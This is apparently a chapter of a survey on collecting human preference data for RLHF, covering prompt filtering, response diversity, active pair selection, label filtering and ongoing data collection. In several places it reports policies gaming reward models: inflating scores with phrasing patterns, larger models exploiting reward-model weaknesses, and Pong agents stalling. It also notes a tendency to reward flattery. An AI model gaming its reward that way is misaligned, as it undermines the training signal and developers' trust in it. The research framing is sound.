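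To find out why, they looked at the scores on the new prompts. Their reward model compared each of the policy's responses with a reference, which was the known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier answers for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good, and about 90% of the new prompts scored higher. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained phrasing patterns that inflated the score. The problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

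They therefore kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added these to the original million. They also moved coding and mathematics to the start of training, because programs and known solutions make those answers easier to check. Together, the two changes raised the overall score on one of the team's own test sets by 1.1 points. The reward model still makes the same errors on the dropped prompts, but the policy has fewer chances to learn to exploit those errors. The filter also removes prompts on which the policy scored high because its answers really were good.

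### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Shen and colleagues report that their original million prompts came from public sources and human annotators, and the 5 million new ones mostly from open collections. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists three sources of data for its reward model: HelpSteer3, newer human preference data, and part of a dataset from Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote on two models' answers. The RLHF training set in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also combines HelpSteer3 with Arena data, and adds synthetic safety examples. Neither report gives the proportions in its section on RLHF.

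NVIDIA's later reports describe a list of prompts that changes in response to the model's failures. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The team ran several rounds of RLHF, tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks after each round, and collected data to address the weaknesses it found. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) started from a similar mixture, added new preference data, updated the examples about the model's identity and abilities, and put more emphasis on stopping the model from mixing languages. This approach directs effort to known problems, but a kind of request missing from the benchmarks can stay missing from the training data round after round.

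Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the largest recent releases of human preference data for language models. But as of November 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developer had published all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

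## Generating the responses that raters compare

For each prompt, a developer has to produce a candidate set, which is the set of responses that raters will see. Raters can only express preferences among these responses. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and wants a reply that draws on their faith. If every candidate offers secular advice, the rater picks the best secular reply, and the reward model gets no evidence that anyone wanted something else. The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which researchers at Meta studied how often this happens and what a developer can do about it.

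### Models, temperature and number

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks an unlikely next word. The software raises each possible word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. If only two words are possible, with chances of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the likelier word's chance rises to 99% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 75% at 2.

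Sampling at a higher temperature makes the responses to a prompt more varied but also worse. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a paper on combining sources of preference data, sampled responses from Llama 3.1 8B at temperatures of 0.7, 2 and 3. A reward model gave lower scores to the responses from the higher temperatures.

Developers can also generate responses with several models. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a set of five responses per prompt. A mid-sized Qwen model at a temperature of 0.25 writes a fairly strong and consistent answer. A smaller Qwen model writes two more, at 0.7 and 1.0, a Llama model writes one so that another model family is included, and a very small Qwen model writes one that is meant to be weak. Weak answers make comparisons easy, but the reward model may learn to reward the strong model's habits, as in the earlier example of accuracy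 and flattery.

More responses per prompt give more pairs, but raters have to read all of them, and how much a developer learns depends on what it asks raters to do. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares two datasets on this point. In PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations about values, people scored each response from 1 to 100, so every pair has a winner and a margin. In Meta's Community Alignment dataset, people only chose their favorite of four responses, which gives three pairs and leaves the order of the other three responses unknown.

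### How alike the responses are

Developers usually draw the responses independently, so the model generates each one without the others in its input. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, four draws produce four versions of it.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar responses to the same request are across more than 70 language models, and report 25 of the models in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and had each model answer each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. They used a program to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared these lists to score the similarity of two responses, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Using different models added less variety than one might expect,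 since the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to unrelated requests as a reference point, and these score only about 0.1. But two responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison implies. Neither group measured how similar people's own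 answers would be.

The critics' own data still show a strong concentration. They asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The responses contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of these appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors. Five of the models wrote most of these lists. These models could evidently produce unusual metaphors, but rarely gave one as their only answer.

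*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model trained to follow instructions can often describe the range of answers people would give, but the answers it gives when a program asks for one at a time don't add up to that range. The paper traces the problem to training after the initial stage on web text. Raters may contribute to it, because people tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. A developer who trains on such preferences and then uses the new model to write the next candidates may therefore get an even narrower set. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on example answers can also give answers that are more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

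### What people chose and what models wrote

Similar wording doesn't matter much if the responses still differ in ways people care about. The Meta team tested whether the responses offered a choice of values, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

- Traditional versus secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put less weight on these and more on reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
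- Survival versus self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust and tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values stress environmental protection, equality for women and gay people, acceptance of foreigners, and a say in political and economic decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?" Each participant saw 20 of these at random, with four short responses to each, and picked a favorite. To get three of the responses, the researchers told a model to vary the values, then selected by hand one response for each end of a value dimension and one balanced response. The fourth was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary answer. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two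 dimensions above, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

A choice counted as 1 if the response was secular-rational or favored self-expression values, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or favored survival values. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. Scores centered on "balanced" but varied widely within every country. Differences between countries were small, which the researchers attribute to the everyday, mostly nonpolitical prompts.

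The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. It had agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of test cases, depending on language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

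The models' English scores matched those of only 41% of people, where a match means scoring at least as high on each dimension as the lowest-scoring model on that dimension. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, since participants picked the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers left these choices out of the main analysis because the Llama answer usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression option, which gave those values two of the four options. Including the choices moved people's scores toward self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

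Leaving them out also means each person's score is based on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so an American who picked the Llama answer 61% of the time would have only five or six choices left for both dimensions together. Some of the spread in people's scores is therefore due to chance, which makes the 41% imprecise.

### The arithmetic of independent draws

A more direct measure for a developer is how often a set of four responses contains a given value at all. With independent draws at a temperature of 1, the average across models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If each response has a probability p of expressing the value, the chance that at least one of four does is

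1 − (1 − p)^4

Setting this equal to 15% gives a p of about 4%, and setting it to 30% gives about 8.5%. With a p of 4%, a set of two responses, the usual number in a comparison, would include a traditional one only about 8% of the time. A developer who wanted a traditional response in 60% of sets would have to draw 23 responses per prompt.

This calculation assumes that p is the same for every prompt and model. If p varies, extra draws help less. In the extreme case, 15% of prompts would always get a traditional answer and the rest never would, so the 23 responses would do no better than four. Raising the temperature isn't a reliable solution either. The researchers also tried lower temperatures and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values, because choosing words more randomly doesn't necessarily change an answer's outlook.

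### Asking for four different answers

The Meta team's solution was to prompt one model to write all four responses in a single output, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The model has its earlier responses in context and can make the next one different, which it can't do when it writes each one separately.

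For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one answer welcomed the break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested working for just five minutes, and one said that life isn't all about productivity.

Across the models, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither type.

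To test whether this changes what a model can learn, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM prompts, using 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing. The first had independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the second had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had Llama responses generated with the new instruction. GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed a chosen value. The researchers trained models on those labels and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means that training changed nothing. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which was first trained to imitate the chosen responses and then trained with DPO, were as follows.

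| Value that the labels favored | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, request for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The researchers tested three ways of fine-tuning (training an existing model further) on two sizes of Llama. With the varied sets, most win rates were between about 70% and 90%, though those for secular-rational values were 55% to 70%. Using 21 models helped a little with the values that single-model sets lacked, with win rates of 53% to 59% for traditional values and 60% to 65% for survival values, but one model with the right instruction did much better. A plausible reason is that when all four responses express the same values, the judge rates them as tied. The researchers broke ties arbitrarily,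 so many labels in the uniform datasets were close to random.

In the reinforcement learning runs, models trained on independently drawn responses tended to collapse, in the worst case answering "no" to almost every statement. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger KL penalty for these datasets than for the varied one. That penalty would by itself lower the models' win rates, so it may explain part of the gap in these runs. But DPO did not need a different penalty for each dataset, and its results show the same gap.

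### How far the result reaches

GPT-4o, not people, supplied the labels in these experiments. This hardly weakens the negative finding, since models trained on uniform responses failed to learn even GPT-4o's preferences. The positive finding is weaker because it shows that a model can learn what GPT-4o regards as traditional, which may differ from what a religious user would like. GPT-4o also judged one value at a time, while a person weighs values together with accuracy, length and tone, so human votes on the same responses would probably contain a fainter signal about values. The researchers call the positive result comparatively weak because they measured only two dimensions and would have liked to show an improvement for many kinds of preference.

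In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) independently support the negative finding. They tracked how models' stances on topics such as immigration changed during training. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected responses expressed nearly identical values. Training with DPO on one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, changed the share of supportive, neutral or opposing answers by at most 13 percentage points on the three topics they report. Earlier training on example answers had changed the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points in one model. Preference training did change the models' stances when Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose pairs clearly differed in values. But SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points using the same UltraFeedback data, so their conclusion that standard preference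 data rarely changes stances is too strong for some methods.

The Meta team then used its method with human raters to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by the 3,603 people described earlier. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, raters chose among three responses generated with the new instruction and one ordinary response. In later rounds, they chose among four varied responses. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same responses. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing.

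Llama 3.3 70B generated every response, so raters chose among outlooks that one model could produce and express well. If its traditional answers are clumsy or stereotyped, people with traditional values may vote against them, making those values look less popular than they are. Llama also generated the 1,146 English prompts that the researchers fixed in advance. It was instructed to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, so comparisons on those subjects depend on what raters chose to ask.

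Responses that vary in values may not vary in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), another Meta study with three of the same authors, examined whether raters reward responses that agree with the user. A model graded each response's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to open endorsement. Both responses received the same grade in 69.8% of the Community Alignment pairs, compared with 51.8% for votes from Chatbot Arena and 39.6% for Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, and Chatbot Arena usually pairs responses from two different models. Still, most Community Alignment pairs didn't let raters choose between a more and a less agreeable answer, so a reward model can learn little from them about whether raters favor agreement.

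When one response was more agreeable than the other, Community Alignment's raters showed almost no preference between them. They chose the more agreeable response in 15.8% of all pairs and the less agreeable one in 14.3%. The contrast with Chatbot Arena was greatest when the user had made a moral or personal claim that the grader considered wrong. In those cases, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge.

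### Other ways to get variety

The wording of the prompt used to generate responses affects how they differ, and therefore which of the raters' preferences the data can capture. *SIMPLEMIX* includes a prompt that asks for another response unlike all the previous ones, and suggests changes in tone, formality, strategy, judgment, conciseness or structure. Raters' choices between these responses will probably reveal more about the style they like than about their outlook on life.

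Verbalized sampling has the model list several responses and estimate a probability for each, and a program then draws from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it for collecting training data because it can bring out less typical answers. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has the model first state what the response should do, at a high temperature, and then write the response at a lower one. In a test with DPO, models reached higher reward at the same diversity than when both steps used one temperature. A developer can also generate extra responses and keep the most dissimilar ones, as *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) does when it reduces 20 candidates to four.

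Two projects start from views that people have already expressed, so the range of views doesn't come from a model. *PLURAL* (2026) takes individuals' answers to international values surveys and has language models write one response that each person would be expected to prefer and one that they would not. It picks at random among three models from different companies to reduce the influence of any one model's style. The researchers checked the responses by hand for stereotypes and for consistency with the survey answers. But the people surveyed never saw the responses, so the preferences in the dataset are a model's predictions.

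*CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models match the preferences of online communities, uses Reddit comments. A program picks comments that are relevant to a request but unlike one another, rejects any too similar to one already chosen, and mixes popular with unpopular and positive with negative ones. These sets can include opinions that a chatbot would rarely write. People wrote the comments for other Reddit users, so a reward model trained on them would have to judge a chatbot's answers based on a rather different kind of writing.

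## Picking which pairs to label

A team with 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each has 280,000 possible pairs, far more than it can usually pay people to judge. The simplest solution is to pick some at random. Active selection instead uses an algorithm to pick the pairs whose labels it estimates will improve the reward model most. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes the usual loop.

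1. Train a reward model on the labels collected so far.
2. Generate a large pool of unlabeled pairs.
3. Score each pair, or each possible batch, by how much its labels should improve the reward model.
4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to raters, add their answers to the data, and start again.

Scoring the pairs is the hard part. The ideal score is the value of information, meaning how much a pair's label would improve the final policy. Computing it would require working out the best policy after every possible answer to every possible question, so algorithms use substitutes that need less computation.

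### Disagreement between reward models

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If each prediction is a plain choice between the two options, and a fraction p of the models prefers the first, the variance is

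score = p(1 − p)

With five models, a 3-2 split scores 0.24, a 4-1 split scores 0.16, and a 5-0 split scores 0. A pair with a 5-0 split stays at the bottom of the list whether the models are all right or all make the same mistake, so raters never correct the mistakes that all five share.

The earlier example of accuracy and flattery shows how models come to share an error. If five reward models train on that example's votes and all start with both weights at zero, all five learn to favor a flattering response over an equally accurate plain one. This comparison scores 0, although it is the one raters need to see.

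Starting the models from different weights can help. The votes determine only the sum of the two weights, so a model that starts with 2 on accuracy and 0 on flattery ends at 1.5 and −0.5 and favors the plain response. One such model among five raises the score to 0.16. But reward models built on the same language model start out much alike, so they may still share the error.

Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation, and in tests with simulated raters it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Results for language models are mixed too. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used disagreement to choose among real human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement, probably because the uncertainty estimates were poor. In a synthetic test, they correlated only weakly with the true values even in the best case. *Subspace Inference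 Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Active selection beat random choice when it used an ensemble or either of two other methods, but failed with dropout (which gets varied predictions by switching off random parts of one network). With the paper's own method, it only matched random choice.

### Close calls between different responses

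The expression p(1 − p) also appears in a rule that needs only one reward model. Here p is the predicted probability that a rater picks the first response. For a reward model with a single feature, statisticians measure how much a comparison reveals about the feature's weight by

information = (difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p)

A pair whose responses differ by 1 provides 0.25 units of information if the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning, but only 0.05 if it gives one of them a 95% chance. A pair of near-copies that differ by 0.1 provides 0.0025 when the chances are equal. The most useful pairs therefore contain clearly different responses of similar quality. Shen, Sun and Ton compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

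With many features, the information forms a matrix, and D-optimal design picks the batch that maximizes the matrix's determinant. The determinant is zero if the data leave any combination of weights undetermined. In the flattery example, it is still zero after a million votes, but one comparison between two accurate responses, one flattering and one plain, makes it positive. D-optimal design would therefore pick that comparison immediately, if the pool contains it and the reward model represents accuracy and flattery as separate features.

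Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight scoring rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of this classical approach, applied to the reward model's final layer, performed best and most consistently. Comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another made labeling considerably more efficient. Such comparisons would also help determine the baseline scores that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

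### Inventing behavior to judge

Rules like these choose from a pool that already exists. ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, constructs new behavior and asks a user to label it. It simulates the behavior with a model of the environment, so the agent doesn't have to do anything dangerous for the user to call it unsafe. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the marks. To construct a query, ReQueST searches for the behavior that maximizes

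usefulness + λ × log(probability of the behavior)

The second term is a realism penalty, which is larger for behavior that would rarely occur. With λ at zero, the search can produce behavior that a user cannot make sense of. With a very high λ, it never gets far from ordinary behavior. ReQueST measures usefulness by four criteria and makes a separate query for each:

- High uncertainty. The networks in the ensemble disagree about the behavior.
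- High predicted reward. The reward model rates the behavior as excellent. If the user disagrees, the query has found an error that a policy would learn to exploit.
- Low predicted reward. The reward model rates the behavior as terrible. Such queries add examples of unsafe behavior, which ordinary data often lacks, and let the user check what the model treats as unsafe.
- Novelty. The behavior is far from everything the user has labeled, whatever its predicted reward.

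The two reward criteria can expose confident errors because they don't depend on disagreement between the networks. Novelty can also expose these errors by chance, but uncertainty can't reveal an error that every network makes.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right, close to it. Early in training, the good states in the reward model's data were up and to the right of the start, so the model predicted that going even farther in that direction would be good. The high-reward criterion therefore produced queries in the far corner, the user marked them as neutral, and the model corrected its prediction. By the end it recognized all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines queried the user only about behavior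 that an agent had produced in the training environment. They learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

Much of this gap arose because the baselines almost never reached the trap, as the researchers intended. They had also set λ to zero for this task, so ReQueST could ask about any point on the map. When they let another baseline ask about random points on the map, ReQueST's advantage was that it learned faster. Removing the uncertainty criterion made the results worse, while removing any one of the others did not. In a car racing game, the low-reward criterion mattered most, and strictly realistic queries worked best. ReQueST beat the baselines in this game even though training and test conditions were the same. On the map and in a digit-recognition task, however, it did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse, when the researchers tested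 it under the training conditions. All the users were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well people would label such behavior.

### Is it better than random choice?

Three papers from 2026 tested active selection on language models and reached different conclusions.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection over random choice. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy being trained writes the responses for each new round of labels. Their selection rule first picks the prompts to which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs among those with the largest gap between the scores that DPO implicitly assigns. AI judges supplied the labels. With GPT-5 as the judge, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting model 54.7% of the time, compared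 with 49.0% for active selection. Each cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice. The extra computing time would matter less if every label came from a highly paid expert.

Active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B, one of the weaker models, when Oh and colleagues used a weak judge to train it to be harmless. Its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points with random choice, because some runs collapsed, but by 0.4 points with active selection. The researchers suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings. But on a general instruction dataset with the same judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random choice. Each average covers only three runs, so a single collapse can produce differences of this size.

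Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report gains from a rule that looks for pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For each pair, the reward model estimates the difference between the two scores, along with a margin of error. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|

A pair with an estimated difference of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, because the winner is clear even though the estimate is imprecise. A pair at 0.2 ± 0.6 scores 0.4, so it goes to raters first. In theory, this rule can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of pair, and raters have a clear preference of size 1 in 99 of them and a faint preference of size 0.1 in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, dividing labels about equally among the kinds requires 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, while this rule requires 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

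They tested the rule on human votes from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, training only a final layer on top of a fixed Gemma 2 model. Across 50 runs, the resulting reward models predicted held-out votes more accurately than those trained on random pairs or on pairs from four other active rules. They were also better at picking the best of eight responses, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of these differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun didn't train a policy, and they leave open how much a better reward model improves one.

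*ActiveUltraFeedback* starts with responses from 30 models. Its two new rules select pairs that may differ widely in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that the first response is better. DRTS draws a plausible score at random for each response, within the reward model's uncertainty, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. After DPO training, the policy's average score on four benchmarks rose by 0.127 with DRTS, 0.120 with DeltaUCB and 0.046 with random pairs. Both rules did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random choice did with 60,000. Choosing the most uncertain pair raised the score by only 0.016, and two rules designed to find the best responses also did worse than random choice.

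| | Oh and colleagues | Zhao and Jun | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Unpredictable prompts, then the largest score gap | Winner most in doubt | Largest plausible quality gap |
| Source of responses | The current policy | An existing dataset | 30 models |
| What they trained | Policies of up to 7 billion parameters | The final layer of a reward model | An 8-billion-parameter policy and reward model |
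| Labels | AI judges, 10,000 examples per dataset | Human votes, in batches of 50 | An AI judge, up to 60,000 pairs in the main test |
| Main measures | Win rate and benchmarks | Accuracy on votes and best of eight | Benchmarks for policies and reward models |
| Compared with random choice | No consistent gain | Better | Better with the two new rules |

Oh and colleagues and *ActiveUltraFeedback* both looked for large gaps, so the selection rule alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The source of the responses probably matters more. Responses that one model writes to the same prompt tend to be similar, so even the best pair may be little more informative than a random one. Thirty models of very different ability produce a wider range of responses to choose from.

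Which selection method looks best also depends on the measure. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choosing the most uncertain pair produced a reward model at least as good as random choice did, but a worse policy. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice on the four policy benchmarks came from one of them, AlpacaEval 2. The best average policy score, a gain of 0.137, came from a method that used no labels. It always paired a response from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model and assumed the large model's was better. So a policy can score well by learning what separates strong models from weak ones, which may differ from what raters want. Random pairs produced a much better reward model than those pairs did, and also did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though in that case only with large datasets.

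Other work reports larger reductions in labeling but doesn't isolate the effect of selection. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Its method directs labels toward uncertain cases, but it also updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive and changes the training signal. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer comparison of several selection rules on mathematics problems. For one base model, four rounds of labeling raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 23.5% to 34.6% with random selection, and to 39.4% with a rule that combines unpredictability and preference gaps, much like the one Oh and colleagues used. Mathematics answers are right or wrong, so a label on them is more informative than a choice between two acceptable chatbot replies.

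### Dropping pairs after raters have judged them

Developers also select pairs after raters have judged them, for example when they discard weak preferences or pairs of similar responses. Ties are also lost if the training data records only a winner and a loser. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and counted each one as half a vote for each clip. They discarded only the pairs that raters could not compare.

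Dropping ties exaggerates the preferences that remain. Suppose 100 raters compare a long answer with a short one, and 60 see no difference, 25 prefer the long answer and 15 the short one. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the long answer gets 55% of the votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.20. Without the ties, it gets 25 of 40 votes, or 62.5%, and the gap is 0.51. The same judgments then produce a reward for the extra length that is two and a half times as large.

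The best argument for filtering is that many labels are wrong. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, shuffled differently for each model. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average favored the response the rater had rejected. They then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

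Wang and colleagues next trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the weakest fifth improved the results. The strongest tenth was not the best training set either, because the reward model quickly fit it almost perfectly but learned surface patterns. Replacing the firm labels with less certain ones largely fixed this.

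However, the ten models learned from the same votes, so they mostly reflect the majority. A negative strength can result from a careless label or from an unusual rater's honest preference, and the calculation can't be used to tell which. GPT-4's judgments may also favor the majority's taste. A developer who reverses such labels removes some mistakes, but may also change a minority's votes to match the majority's view.

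Filtering can also remove the comparisons that connect responses to one another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on theory in which learning from limited data depends on both the size of the preference gaps and how well the comparisons connect the responses. If four responses have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a developer who keeps only the pairs with a gap of at least 3 is left with one very easy comparison, between the best and the worst. The developer then learns nothing from the votes about the two in the middle. Close comparisons matter most for a policy that already writes decent answers, because it has to choose among good responses.

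Filters can do no better than random choice when only a few pairs are needed. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), a language model turns 20 labeled pairs into written principles for another model to follow. The average win rate was 69.8% with random pairs, higher than with pairs picked for high or low quality or for large or small gaps.

### Keeping part of the budget random

A team that uses active selection should reserve part of its budget for random pairs. A fifth is a reasonable starting point, though the best share will depend on the task. With 10,000 labels, an algorithm would choose 8,000 pairs, and the team would draw the other 2,000 at random from the whole pool. Half of the random pairs would go into training and half into a test set.

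Random draws include pairs on which all the reward models agree. If the models share an error that affects 1% of pairs, 2,000 draws will contain about 20 examples. If the error affects one pair in 1,000, they will contain two on average, with a 14% chance of none, so rare but dangerous topics still need quotas. Random draws also can't find anything that is missing from the pool, just as the baselines on ReQueST's map never learned about the trap. *COACT* adds a more targeted check by spending part of its labeling budget on problems that the model answers consistently but that are unlike those it has already solved correctly.

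The test set has to be random because actively chosen pairs are unusual by design, so accuracy on them doesn't reliably indicate general accuracy. A thousand random pairs are enough to estimate general accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. The team can also use the test set to check whether active selection is worth the extra computing time. It can train one reward model on the other 1,000 random pairs and another on 1,000 actively chosen ones, then compare both on the test set. If the two perform about equally well, the team can choose the remaining pairs at random.

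## Collecting new judgments as the model changes

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play it, and in one test they used only comparisons from the beginning of training. Some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Rater error can't explain this, because a program labeled the comparisons using the real score. As the agents improved, they reached situations that were missing from the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards.

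Any sample of judged behavior can become outdated in this way, because training moves the policy toward responses that raters have not seen. In their main method, Christiano and colleagues therefore collected labels throughout training, but at a falling rate. The rate halved each time the number of training steps doubled, so each doubling added roughly the same number of new labels. The early labels gave the agent a usable reward model from the start, and the later ones kept it up to date.

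### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the same idea to a chatbot at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one. The team had noticed that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the cause was too little data on high-scoring responses. So the team collected comparisons from three sources of increasingly good responses.

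| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The first model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| The best of several responses, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Each week, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, and gave raters the new policies to chat with. The later data added responses in the high-scoring range, where the first model had produced few. These scores come from the final reward model, so they are not independent evidence that the responses were better. The falling accuracy in the table suggests that raters were choosing between good responses that were harder to tell apart.

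Raters clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore compared two policies trained with the same settings and nearly the same amount of data. One policy's reward model learned from the 44,000 comparisons of the first model's responses, and the other's learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each source. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence for collecting judgments of better responses, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of picking the best of 16. Bai and colleagues also think their raters probably improved during the project, which would favor the later data.

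Even the final reward model predicted a larger improvement during training than raters' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single responses at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas in the raters' tests the competing policies wrote every turn. A new chatbot policy changes the prompts as well as the responses, because its earlier answers become part of the next prompt.

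### Trained policies vary less

RLHF makes a policy concentrate on responses that score well, so two responses to the same prompt become more alike. Raters then learn to expect better responses but see smaller differences between the two they compare. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several versions at once, from different points in training and different weekly rounds. This also let them measure progress, since raters compared the versions directly. They did not test how much variety the extra versions added.

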